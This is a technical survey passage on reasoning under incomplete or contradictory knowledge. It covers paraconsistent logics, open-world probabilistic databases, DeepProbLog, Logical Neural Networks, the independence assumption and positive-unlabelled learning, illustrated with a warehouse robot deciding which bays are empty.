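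Paraconsistent logics let a contradictory knowledge base have models, typically by using Belnap's four truth values. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2024) describes a university record in which Ann is an associate professor and also heads a research chair. The ontology states that heads of chairs are full professors and that full professors are not associate professors. In classical logic this contradiction entails every statement, including that Ann is a course. In the four-valued version, "Ann is an associate professor" is both true and false, but it does not follow that Ann is a course.

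Bienvenu and colleagues show that for Horn description logics, which lack "or" and allow only limited negation, earlier methods of answering queries in this way amounted to ignoring the negative axioms, so an answer with contradictory evidence looked the same as one with only supporting evidence. Their query language distinguishes the two, and for Horn description logics the running time still grows only polynomially with the data. A robot could use it to enter only bays for which all the evidence indicates that nobody is there. But if a report that someone is in a bay is missing from the record, its absence can again add a permission to enter.

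Engineers also have to word the axioms carefully. "Every full professor is not an associate professor" and "nothing is both a full and an associate professor" are equivalent in classical logic. In the four-valued version, Ann's record has models under the first wording but none under the second.

Neither approach is simply more cautious than the other. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that their queries for statements with only supporting evidence can miss answers that are valid even under the strict IAR semantics, and can return answers that are invalid even under brave semantics.

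A contradiction can also alert an engineer to an error in the record. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person called Bob and a robot called Robby. The ontology states that only equipment can belong to someone, that only people can own it, that robots are equipment, and that no person is equipment. An extraction program then wrongly records that Bob belongs to Robby, which contradicts these rules.

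To trace such an error, a program looks for explanations, which are the smallest sets of facts and axioms that contradict each other. Here there are two:

- Bob is a person, but belonging to someone makes him equipment.
- Robby is a robot and therefore equipment, but owning something makes Robby a person.

The false report that Bob belongs to Robby is the only recorded fact that appears in both explanations, so it makes sense for an engineer to check it first. Nentidis and colleagues point out that exact methods for finding every explanation do not scale to large knowledge graphs. Practical tools therefore often restrict the ontology language or use methods that miss some explanations.

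In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use contradictions to check a knowledge base against a language model. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. A paraconsistent reasoner then combines the answers with the knowledge base. In a test on medication safety, with 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements, the system found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors. The errors included inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The contradictions did not spread to the other statements.

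On two sets of factual questions, asking the model both ways raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by about 6 percentage points compared with asking for a single verdict. But the system abstained when the two answers conflicted or when the model could neither verify nor refute the statement, so some of the gain may have come from skipping hard questions.

### When most absent facts are false

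The base-rate objection is that closure is usually right, because most statements missing from a record are false. Nickel and colleagues note that Freebase contained over 450,000 actors and 250,000 films, giving more than 112 billion possible pairs, but each actor appears in only a few films. If the average is 20 films and Freebase lists half of them, about 4.5 million true pairs are missing, or one in 25,000 absent pairs. By the 1/p rule, leaving a randomly chosen pair open is better only if an error is more than 25,000 times as bad as an unanswered question.

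Experiments by Álvez and colleagues show that a record with large gaps can still be more useful when closed. They applied several versions of the closed-world assumption to SUMO's structural knowledge and tested the ontology on a very large set of commonsense questions derived from WordNet, a database of English words. Its competency improved by more than 50%, even though almost 30% of the structural knowledge was missing.

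The objection is correct for many uses, but the relevant probability is that of the fact someone asks about, and people rarely ask about random pairs. A film fan who asks whether an actor was in a certain film probably has some reason to think so, so the chance that the missing fact is true is much higher than one in 25,000. In the warehouse, even the average probability is high, because one in ten unviewed bays holds a person.

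The risk of error also grows when a conclusion depends on several missing facts. Treating one unviewed bay as empty is right 90% of the time. If a route crosses ten such bays, with independent occupancy, the chance that all ten are empty is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A reasoner using the closed-world assumption would conclude that the route is clear and be wrong about two times in three.

How often the closed-world assumption gives a wrong answer also depends on the question, even when the same fact is missing. If Freebase lacks Kim's birthplace, a closed-world system answers "no" when asked about any particular city, which is wrong for at most one city. But it also answers "no" when asked whether Kim was born anywhere, which is always wrong.

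### A system that never acts

An open-world system without negative evidence may never act. Reiter's teaching database records that two of the four teachers, a and b, teach student B. When asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns c and d, while an open-world system returns nobody. In the 1,000 bays, the fully open reading produces no errors because the robot never gets permission to enter.

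The reply is that someone can inspect the unviewed bays. Suppose a mobile camera with the same error rates scans the 200 bays that the fixed cameras never covered. It detects 18 of the 20 people there and raises 9 false alarms, which leaves 173 bays with blank scans, 2 of them occupied. Including bays from the first scan, the selective policy now clears 865 bays, 10 of them wrongly. Closure without the extra scans clears 892, 28 of them wrongly. The 200 scans prevent 18 errors, about one for every 11 scans, and wrongly block 9 empty bays. The warehouse has a list of where to send the camera because the policy keeps unviewed bays undecided.

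A system can also ask too often, as most of the language models tested on ClosureBench did. Belardinelli and colleagues compare these models with robot planners built on language models, which have asked people for help when the evidence was already sufficient to decide.

Even when a question is open, the answer may not matter. If the robot can deliver its pallet to bay B, which a guard has just checked, nobody needs to find out whether bay C is empty.

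## Expressing "unknown" in numbers

Many programs that use the scores from perception networks work with probabilities, so an engineer needs a number to represent the unknown occupancy of bay C. An engineer who chooses 0.5, the obvious candidate, is making the definite claim that half of all bays with this number hold a person. In the warehouse with 1,000 bays, only one in ten unviewed bays held a person.

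The error grows when a query combines several bays. Suppose a route crosses ten unviewed bays and the program gives each an independent probability of 0.5 that somebody is in it. The chance that all ten are empty is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The engineer knew nothing about these bays, yet the program computes a probability of about 0.999 that somebody is on the route.

The number also depends on the wording of the question. If the supervisor of bay C is Ana, Ben or Carla, giving each 0.5 makes a total of 1.5 instead of 1. Giving each a third corrects the total, but the question "Is it Ana?", asked by itself, would have got 0.5.

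A range avoids these problems. If each bay's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability that all ten are empty can be too. A range also distinguishes a bay with a well-tested score of 0.5, which gets a range of 0.5 to 0.5, from a bay that nobody has looked at, which gets a range of 0 to 1. A single number is justified for a measured base rate, such as the 10% for unviewed bays, because it is based on evidence.

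### ProbLog and DeepProbLog

ProbLog extends the closed-world programs of Prolog with probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, explain it with a burglar alarm. The program has four uncertain facts: a burglary (0.1), an earthquake (0.2), Mary hearing the alarm (0.5) and John hearing it (0.4). Its rules state that a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and that a person calls if the alarm sounds and they hear it. The probability that Mary calls follows in four steps:

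1. Choose which of the uncertain facts are true. Four facts allow 16 choices.
2. For each choice, add everything that the rules derive from it. The result is a possible world. Choosing "burglary" and "Mary hears the alarm" adds "the alarm sounds" and "Mary calls".
3. Multiply the probabilities of the individual choices, which ProbLog treats as independent. For this world the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.024.
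4. Add up the probabilities of all the worlds in which Mary calls.

The total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. To avoid listing every world, ProbLog first turns the query into a formula, here "Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake". It then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

The closed-world assumption applies at step 2. A world contains the chosen facts and whatever follows from them, and every other atom is false in it. If the program has no fact or rule for deriving that Anna hears the alarm, she calls in none of the 16 worlds, so the probability that she calls is 0.

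In the loading bays, the network scored person(bay A) at 0.94 and person(bay B) at 0.08, and it had no image of bay C. With these scores as ProbLog facts, the entry rule permits the robot to enter bay A with probability 0.06, bay B with probability 0.92 and bay C with probability 1, so the bay with no image appears to be the safest. An engineer can prevent this by writing a fact for bay C with the base rate of 0.1, but has to remember to do so for every bay without an image.

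DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities. A program declares that a certain network classifies an image into one of several values, such as the digits 0 to 9. The network's last layer makes the scores add up to 1, and ProbLog uses them as the probabilities of the corresponding facts. For two images of digits, the probability that they sum to 8 is

P(sum = 8) = Σᵢ P(first = i) × P(second = 8 − i)

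with i running from 0 to 8. The training data can therefore consist of pairs of images labelled only with their sum, and nobody has to label the individual digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate training with a game in which a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network takes pictures of the coins as input and gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, while the current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. DeepProbLog also computes how fast this result changes with each input probability: 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the ball. If the player lost, training lowers the probability of a win, and the first coin's probability receives the largest correction. Ordinary backpropagation then adjusts the network's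 parameters accordingly.

DeepProbLog takes probabilities from neural networks but keeps ProbLog's semantics, so an atom that neither a network nor a rule supports still has probability 0.

### A ceiling for absent facts

Probabilistic databases have the same gap. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) describes the standard kind, which stores a probability for each listed fact, treats the facts as independent and gives every unlisted fact probability 0. In 2016, İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck proposed an open-world version, in which each unlisted fact may have any probability from 0 to a single upper limit, λ. Choosing a probability for every unlisted fact produces an ordinary probabilistic database, called a completion. The answer to a query is the range from its lowest to its highest probability across all completions.

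Suppose fact A has probability 0.8, fact B is absent and has unknown probability b, and λ is 0.3. "A and B" has probability 0.8b, which is 0 when b is 0 and 0.24 when b is 0.3. "A and not B" has probability 0.8(1 − b), which is 0.8 when b is 0 and 0.56 when b is 0.3.

| Statement | Closed world (λ = 0) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.8 |
| A and not B | 0.8 | 0.56 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
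| B or not B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For these statements, the closed-world answer is always one end of the range, and negation determines which. It is the lowest value for "A and B", so closure understates the chance, and the highest for "A and not B". A robot looking for an empty bay asks the second kind of question, so closure gives it the most optimistic answer in the range. The method also keeps an advantage of reasoning over whole worlds. In the last row, "B or not B" is certain because it holds in every completion, whereas Kleene's logic left it undecided.

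With the other probabilities fixed, the result changes linearly with the probability of any one absent fact, so the extremes occur where each absent fact has probability 0 or λ. If a query contains no negation, raising a fact's probability cannot lower the result, so the program only has to compute the result with all absent facts at 0 and with all at λ. When an ordinary probabilistic database can answer such a query efficiently, the open-world version can too. With negation, a program may have to search through combinations. For example, if B and C are both absent and λ is 0.8, "exactly one of B and C" has a probability of 0.32 when both are at 0.8, but 0.8 when one is at 0.8 and the other at 0.

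Someone still has to choose λ. Friedman and Van den Broeck note that knowledge bases extracted from the web, such as NELL and YAGO, consist almost entirely of facts with probabilities above 0.95, because the extraction programs keep only their most confident results. The cut-off could serve as λ, since a discarded fact presumably scored below it, but a ceiling of 0.95 excludes very little and is valid only if the scores are accurate. The argument also fails for bay C, which never had a score. Using a base rate instead is not safe, because individual probabilities can exceed the average. If one unviewed bay in ten is occupied overall, the bay next to the coffee machine may be occupied half the time, and a λ of 0.1 would exclude the correct probability. A λ that is too low, like a wrong declaration of completeness, lets the system rule out something true.

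Setting λ cautiously high has the opposite drawback, because the ranges widen as a query involves more absent facts. With λ = 0.3, the probability that one unviewed bay is empty lies between 0.7 and 1. The probability that all ten unviewed bays on a route are empty lies between about 0.03 (0.7¹⁰) and 1. Friedman and Van den Broeck give a more extreme example. Their database covers 500 people, each listed in at most one of three tables, for scientists, residents of Los Angeles and residents of Springfield. The closed-world probability that some scientist lives in Springfield is 0, but the open-world upper bound is only 10⁻¹⁹¹ below 1, because it gives every person a substantial chance of being a scientist and of living in Springfield.

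Their remedy is to limit the average probability in a table, which requires only a summary statistic. Suppose the ten bays on the route are the whole table and their average probability of being occupied is at most 0.1. Their probabilities then sum to at most 1. In the worst case, three bays are at 0.3, one is at 0.1 and the rest are at 0, so the chance of a clear route is at least 0.7³ × 0.9, or about 0.31, instead of 0.03.

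In the example with 500 people, Friedman and Van den Broeck allow averages of at most 5% for scientists and 0.5% for residents of Springfield. The upper bound falls to 0.96, which is more reasonable, but the range still starts at 0. For Los Angeles, with a limit of 50%, the bound stays within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The limits also make computation harder, because the program has to determine which absent facts should receive the available probability. Friedman and Van den Broeck give an efficient exact method for one class of queries and an approximation for a larger class, but they prove that the problem is hard in general, even for some queries that are easy without the limits.

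These databases also need a finite list of things, so a bay D that nobody entered has no probability. Applying the same λ to infinitely many independent facts would not work, because infinitely many of them would almost certainly be true. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) makes the probabilities shrink instead. In its example, a table links the letters A to D with whole numbers, and an unlisted link to the number i has probability 2⁻ⁱ. The probabilities then have a finite sum, and any finite combination of facts remains possible. However, every absent fact again has a specific probability, and somebody has to justify the rate at which these probabilities shrink.

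### Logical Neural Networks

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, build ranges into the network itself. Their network has one neuron for each basic statement and one for each "and", "or", "not" or "if" in the rules. Every neuron holds a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the truth of its part of a formula. A threshold α, which lies above ½ and may be as high as 1, defines four states:

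| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | at most 1 − α | at least α | 0 to 1 |
| True | at least α | at least α | 0.9 to 1 |
| False | at most 1 − α | at most 1 − α | 0 to 0.1 |
| Contradictory | above the upper bound | below the lower bound | lower 0.9, upper 0.05 |

These are close to Belnap's four values, but the bounds also allow intermediate cases. A statement with both bounds at 0.5 is in none of the four states, so the network distinguishes it from an unknown statement.

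Reasoning alternates between two passes. The upward pass computes the bounds of a formula from those of its parts. The downward pass uses the formula's existing bounds to tighten those of its parts. For example, the motion sensor reports that somebody is in bay B or bay C, and this statement has both bounds at 1. The camera's scan gives person(bay B) bounds of 0 and 0.1. No camera has seen bay C, so person(bay C) starts with bounds of 0 and 1. In the downward pass, the lower bound for C rises to that of the whole statement minus the upper bound for B, which is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With α at 0.8, person(bay C) changes from unknown to true.

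A new bound replaces an old one only if it is tighter, so the bounds cannot oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that the passes converge for rules without variables.

Suppose a guard now reports that bay C is empty, which lowers the upper bound of person(bay C) to 0.05. Its lower bound is still 0.9, so the statement is contradictory. Applying the rule in the other direction gives person(bay B) a lower bound of 0.95, above its upper bound of 0.1. The contradiction spreads to the statements in this rule, but the network doesn't derive every statement from it, as classical entailment would.

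Training uses these conflicts. The loss function is

E + Σₖ max(0, Lₖ − Uₖ)

where E is an ordinary prediction error and the sum runs over the neurons. Each contradictory neuron adds the amount by which its lower bound exceeds its upper bound, here 0.85. Training can reduce the loss by weakening a rule or by loosening the bounds of a fact. The loss gives no indication of whether the sensor, the camera or the guard was wrong, so training may well weaken the report that was right.

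The bounds normally describe degrees of truth, which are not probabilities. In the Łukasiewicz logic that the networks commonly use, "p and q" has the value max(0, p + q − 1). If A has the value 0.8 and B lies between 0 and 0.3, the upper bound for "A and B" is 0.1, although two independent facts with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 are both true with probability 0.24. Riegel and colleagues therefore also define a version with different formulas for the lower and upper bounds. They prove that its ranges contain every probability consistent with the initial bounds, as long as some assignment of probabilities satisfies all of those bounds.

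| Statement | Open-world database, λ = 0.3 | Probability bounds in a Logical Neural Network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.3 |
| A and not B | 0.56 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| B or not B | 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

The network's ranges are wider for two reasons. In the first two rows, it does not assume that A and B are independent, which can prevent errors. For example, if two workers always walk together and are in bays B and C 30% of the time, an open-world database with λ = 0.3 gives "people in both bays" a probability of at most 0.09, which is too low, while the network's upper bound of 0.3 is correct. In the last row, the network has the same weakness as Kleene's logic with "B or not B".

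The first of three experiments by Riegel and colleagues uses eight people, some facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom, and eight general rules that do not all fit the facts. Before training, the rules produced 121 contradictions, 117 of them from two rules that another system had learned. Training removed all the contradictions by loosening rules and facts. For example, the lower bound for "friends of smokers smoke" fell to about 65%, while Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier system based on fuzzy logic, rated the rule 96% satisfied despite evidence against it. The experiment shows that the contradiction loss works as intended, but it did not measure whether the loosened rules were closer to the truth.

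The second experiment tests ordinary deduction on LUBM, a synthetic OWL benchmark about universities, with 102,707 facts and 14 queries. The network found every correct answer and no wrong ones, as did the commercial reasoner Stardog. Virtuoso and Blazegraph also gave no wrong answers, but their recall averaged 72% and 78%, respectively. In the third experiment, the network proved all 25 problems it attempted from a library for testing theorem provers. The researchers had started with 937 commonsense problems and removed those with functions or equality, which the network could not handle.

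Riegel and colleagues claim that the bounds make the system resilient to incomplete knowledge. None of the three experiments tests this directly by deleting facts and comparing the results with a closed-world version, and none includes a perception network that misses things.

The original network lacks equality and has to make the unique-name assumption. *Extending Logical Neural Networks Using First-Order Theories* (Evans and Blanco, 2023) adds axioms for "is the same as", so that the network can derive that Fruton is a dog from "Aggie is a dog" and "Aggie is Fruton". The same axioms would let a warehouse system merge two track numbers for one worker. Evans and Blanco present this as a proof of concept, with a small worked example rather than a benchmark, and note that convergence is no longer guaranteed for full first-order logic.

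### Overconfidence among several valid options

DeepProbLog and many similar systems assume that, given the image, a network's facts are independent. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this can make a network overconfident when several answers are equally valid. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. A network outputs a probability r for red and g for green, and training rewards it for satisfying the rule. With independent outputs, the probability that the rule holds is

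P(not both on) = 1 − r × g

This equals 1 only if r or g is 0. To satisfy the rule fully, the network must therefore treat one particular light as certainly off, even if the image gives no reason to choose between them. If r and g are both 0.5, the forbidden case gets a probability of 0.25, and training keeps pushing the network away from these values. A network that assigned a probability to each combination could give the forbidden one 0 and divide the rest according to the evidence.

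The general theorem is that an independent network satisfies a rule with certainty exactly when the outputs fixed at 0 or 1 are enough by themselves to guarantee it. For example, fixing red as off guarantees the traffic-light rule, whatever the output for green. Other rules leave less freedom. If a turnstile shows that exactly one of bays B and C is occupied, the only two solutions are B occupied and C empty, or the reverse. These solutions are separate, so a network that has settled on the wrong one would have to pass through outputs that satisfy the rule less well to reach the other, which makes training difficult.

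Losing an "unknown" this way is serious for a robot. Suppose the images of B and C are too poor to show which bay holds the worker. Each bay should then have a probability of 0.5 of being occupied, and it should be certain that one of them is. An independent network trained to satisfy the turnstile's rule instead places the worker in one bay with certainty, and if that bay is the wrong one, the robot drives into the bay where the worker is. This is the numerical counterpart of a problem with three-valued labels, which could not record that one of two unknown bays must be free.

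One possible defence is to apply the rule after the network makes its predictions. If r and g are both 0.5 and we exclude the forbidden combination, the other three combinations each get a probability of one third, which expresses uncertainty well. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that the loss still pushes the network towards certainty during training, because the rule holds with a probability of only 0.75 before the exclusion.

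Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the problem to the training data instead. The 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy the rule, whereas the standard loss also uses examples that violate it. Their experiment represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. Independent networks trained on both kinds of example learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly, but those trained without violations classified every pair as "both off", even when both lights were on. Both digits in a violating pair must be 1, so the networks can learn from these pairs what a 1 looks like and then use the other pairs to learn to recognise a 0.

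They also tried a single network that chose among the four combinations without assuming independence. It did worse, because whichever of the three permitted combinations had an early lead tended to take most of the probability for all the permitted pairs.

They also reply that independent facts do not prevent a ProbLog program from expressing dependence. In the turnstile case, an engineer can add one hidden fact with probability 0.5 and two rules: if the fact is true, the worker is in bay B, and if it is false, the worker is in bay C. Each bay is then occupied with probability 0.5, and exactly one is occupied in every world.

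van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, concede that such additions work, but note that people usually evaluate these systems on fixed programs without them. They also argue that the digit experiment avoided the difficulty, since its labels contained enough information to identify every digit. They used a different task, in which the label states only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves every label correct, so the data cannot settle which reading is right. All 20 independent networks learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them had swapped the digits, with high confidence.

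The table compares both tasks, with all figures in percentages. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The "even" loss rewards a network for spreading probability equally over all combinations that fit the label.

| Network | Loss | Lights: digits right | Lights: calibration error | Same or different: digits right | Same or different: calibration error |
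|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | standard | 99.87 | 0.22 | 45.01 | 54.96 |
| One choice among four pairs | even | 75.73 | 0.77 | 45.61 | 6.62 |
| Second digit depends on first | standard | 99.91 | 0.09 | 45.00 | 54.97 |
| Second digit depends on first | even | 88.83 | 14.98 | 50.99 | 10.24 |

No network can reliably identify the digits in the second task, so the useful comparison is calibration. With the standard loss, dropping the independence assumption made no difference to calibration on this task. The even loss reduced the calibration error but lowered accuracy on the traffic lights. The independence assumption is therefore one obstacle to well-calibrated uncertainty, but removing it is not enough.

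The two sides are mostly discussing different cases. Independence does little harm when the data determine each fact, as in the traffic-light experiment with violations. It also does no harm when a single fact is unknown by itself, since a network can give person(bay C) any probability without affecting the other bays. A theorem in the 2025 paper shows that an independent network can represent every degree of uncertainty between the competing readings only if each input has either one reading or two that differ in a single fact. The turnstile fails this condition because its two readings differ in two facts. Blocked views create linked unknowns like these, so a system that needs to express "unknown" is likely to encounter the problem.

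*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that tries to keep the speed of independent predictions while letting facts depend on one another. The model starts with every fact hidden and reveals the facts in steps. Predictions within a step are independent of each other but depend on what earlier steps revealed. Once the model has placed the worker in bay B, it can conclude that bay C is empty. On another run, it may place the worker in C and conclude that B is empty. The variation across repeated runs shows how uncertain the model is.

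On a digit-addition task designed to be ambiguous, one version of this model identified 71% of the digits, compared with 43% for DeepProbLog, and reduced the calibration error from 69% to 5%. On a harder variant it identified only 20%, though DeepProbLog identified fewer than 1%. The results on real dashcam images were less clear. The model's calibration error was 19%, compared with 39% for DeepProbLog and 16% for an ensemble of independent networks. DeepProbLog predicted the permitted driving actions slightly better, with an F1 of 64% against 62%.

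In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call independence "a modelling choice" and list several families of systems that represent dependent facts. Independence remains popular because it keeps computation manageable. *DPNL* (2026), which describes a new method for computing answer probabilities, assumes that the outputs for each input are mutually independent. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes using a separate classifier for each concept as common practice.

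The latter paper uses another method, conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability. It uses labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a blurred image of bay B, the set might contain both "occupied" and "empty", which amounts to "unknown". The guarantee holds on average over many images, and only if new images resemble the labelled ones. The method also needs an image, so it cannot be used for bay C without a camera there.

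## Training data in which absent facts count as negatives

A network learns to score facts from true and false examples, but most knowledge bases record only true facts. The usual solution is to label facts missing from the knowledge base as false. This applies the closed-world assumption to the training data and lowers the scores the network assigns, even if the system that later uses those scores treats missing facts as unknown.

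In knowledge-graph completion, the task of predicting missing links, a training program takes a recorded link, such as "Leonard Nimoy played Spock", and replaces one end with a random name. If the graph lacks the new link, the program uses it as a negative example. Most such links are false, but "Zachary Quinto played Spock" is true, and if the graph lacks it, training lowers the score the model gives it. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) describes this random sampling as the dominant training objective in the field. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give another example: medical records list diagnosed diseases, but many people with diabetes have no diagnosis.

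If training leaves out the missing facts, the network sees only positive examples. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* that such a network can fit its examples perfectly by answering "true" to everything. Training therefore needs negatives, or some other constraint that stops the network from accepting every fact.

### From "recorded" to "true"

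Researchers call this kind of data positive-unlabelled, because it contains known positives and other examples that could be either positive or negative. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what a network learns from it under two assumptions. Every recorded fact is true, and the knowledge base records each true fact with the same probability c, whatever the fact's features x. Then:

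P(recorded | x) = P(true | x) × P(recorded | true, x) = c × P(true | x)

The first step holds because the knowledge base records only true facts, and the second because recording does not depend on the features. A network trained to predict whether a fact is recorded estimates the left-hand side, so its score is c times the probability that the fact is true.

Suppose warehouse staff label photographs of bays to train a detector, but mark only a random 40% of the photographs that show a person. Then c is 0.4, and the detector gives a score of 0.36 to a photograph that has a 0.9 probability of showing a person.

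| Probability of a person | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | rejected | accepted |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | rejected | accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | rejected | accepted |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | rejected | rejected |

No score can exceed 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector never reports anyone. The scores still rank the photographs correctly. An engineer who knows c can divide every score by it or, equivalently, lower the threshold to 0.5c, which is 0.2 here.

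Most of the photographs that staff left unmarked may really be empty, but the mislabelled ones are concentrated among those that look most like pictures of people, where they do the most damage. If a photograph shows a person with probability 0.9, learning that nobody marked it lowers the probability only to (0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.84. Most such photographs would therefore be wrongly labelled as negatives. Elkan and Noto's second method enters each one into the training data twice, as a positive example with weight 0.84 and as a negative one with weight 0.16.

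Both methods need a value for c. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the network's average score on recorded examples held out of training. In a synthetic test where c was 0.2, their estimate was 0.193. The estimate is exact only if the features make it certain that the recorded examples are positive. If the marked photographs have an average probability of 0.9 of showing a person, judging by the image alone, their average score is 0.36, and the engineer will underestimate c.

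Elkan and Noto also tested the methods on 2,453 records from a specialised protein database. Their unlabelled examples were 4,906 proteins from a general database, 348 of which belonged in the specialised one. A classifier trained with all the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.947. The weighting method reached 0.942 and division by c reached 0.931, while the best earlier method reached 0.928 and took several hundred times as long. But c was about 0.88 in this test, so the correct threshold was about 0.44, close to the usual 0.5. Treating absent facts as negatives can harm a network much more when the knowledge base records less than half of the true facts.

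### When recording is biased

People rarely choose at random which facts to record. Suppose staff mark 80% of the people standing in the open but only 20% of those partly hidden by pallets. One photograph shows a vague shape in the open that is a person with probability 0.4, and another shows a half-hidden shape that is a person with probability 0.9. If unmarked people count as negatives, the scores are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the vague shape ranks higher. Dividing both scores by the same constant c cannot correct the order.

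The correct divisor is the propensity score, the probability that a true fact with those features gets recorded. The training data alone do not determine it. A model's score of 0.36 could come from a 0.9 probability that the fact is true and a propensity of 0.4, or the other way round, so the engineer needs to know something about how people recorded the facts. For instance, if a curator entered famous people first, the propensity depends on fame.

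One common bias, in which the more obviously true facts are also more likely to be recorded, is less harmful. Bekker and Davis show that it makes the scores too low but leaves their order correct. This result does not apply to the warehouse, where the half-hidden worker was more likely to be a person than the vague shape but less likely to be marked. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) reports experiments in which allowing for biased selection improved the classifiers even when the researchers did not know how the selection worked.

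### Relations that annotators leave out

A scene graph describes an image as a set of relations between objects, such as "car parked on street". An image with N objects and K possible relations has K × N × (N − 1) candidates, far too many for people to check. Annotators also prefer plain words and often write "on" where "parked on" would be equally true and more informative. In Visual Genome, a standard collection of annotated images, "on" has about 830 times as many training examples as "painted on". MOTIFS, a widely used network, recovered 74.3% of the annotated "on" relations and none of the "painted on" relations in its 20 most confident predictions for each image.

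Chiou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Recovering the Unbiased Scene Graphs from the Biased Ones*, treated the unannotated relations as unlabelled and gave each relation its own c. They estimated c during training from the network's average score on annotated cases, then divided the network's scores by c when making predictions. The table gives the percentage of annotated relations found among the 50 most confident predictions when the network was given the correct objects and their positions.

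| Relations | MOTIFS | With division by c |
|---|---|---|
| 15 most frequent | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| 20 in the middle | 30.0 | 42.8 |
| 15 rarest | 3.3 | 31.8 |

The correction reduced performance slightly on the frequent relations and improved it a lot on the rare ones. With a second network, performance rose by 21 percentage points on the rarest relations and fell by 10 on the most frequent. The correction still assumes that annotators choose at random within each relation, so it would not help if they consistently overlooked small or distant cars.

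The test annotations have gaps too. In one image, the corrected network was right to predict "tree growing on hill" but got no credit because the annotators had left it out. *RelWitness* (2026) proposes an audit for such cases in three-dimensional scenes, in which people label each of the networks' predictions supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not observable. An unannotated relation counts as a verified find only if at least two people label it supported. The "not observable" label prevents parts of the scene that nobody could see from being treated as evidence of absence.

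Current methods also try to choose better negatives. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) scores how reliable each unannotated relation is as a negative. The score is high when the relation is unlikely to be a missing positive, conflicts with relations the network predicts with high confidence, and fits the image poorly. Some negatives are still necessary, because the network would otherwise predict too many relations.

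### One label per image

Cole and colleagues measured how much false negatives harm image classifiers. They took four collections of fully labelled images and kept one randomly chosen true label for each training image. They trained networks on the remaining labels and tested them on fully labelled images. The table gives mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks the images that contain a class above those that don't. COCO and VOC contain everyday photographs, and CUB contains photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as colour.

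| Labels used in training | COCO | VOC | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 75.8 | 89.1 | 32.1 |
| One positive and all true negatives | 70.5 | 87.1 | 21.3 |
| One positive, everything else negative | 64.1 | 85.1 | 19.1 |
| One positive and one true negative, the rest ignored | 59.7 | 83.2 | 17.9 |
| One positive, best corrected method | 69.2 | 88.2 | 20.3 |

The first three rows separate two effects of missing labels. On COCO, removing all but one positive label per image lowered the score by 5.3 points. Treating the removed labels as negatives lowered it by another 6.4 points, even though a typical photograph contains only a few of the 80 classes and so almost all the assumed negatives were correct. A small share of false negatives can therefore lower the score as much as losing the labels does.

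The fourth row supports the closed-world assumption. Treating every missing label as negative gave better results on all three collections than using one confirmed negative per image and ignoring the rest, even though a few of the assumed negatives were wrong.

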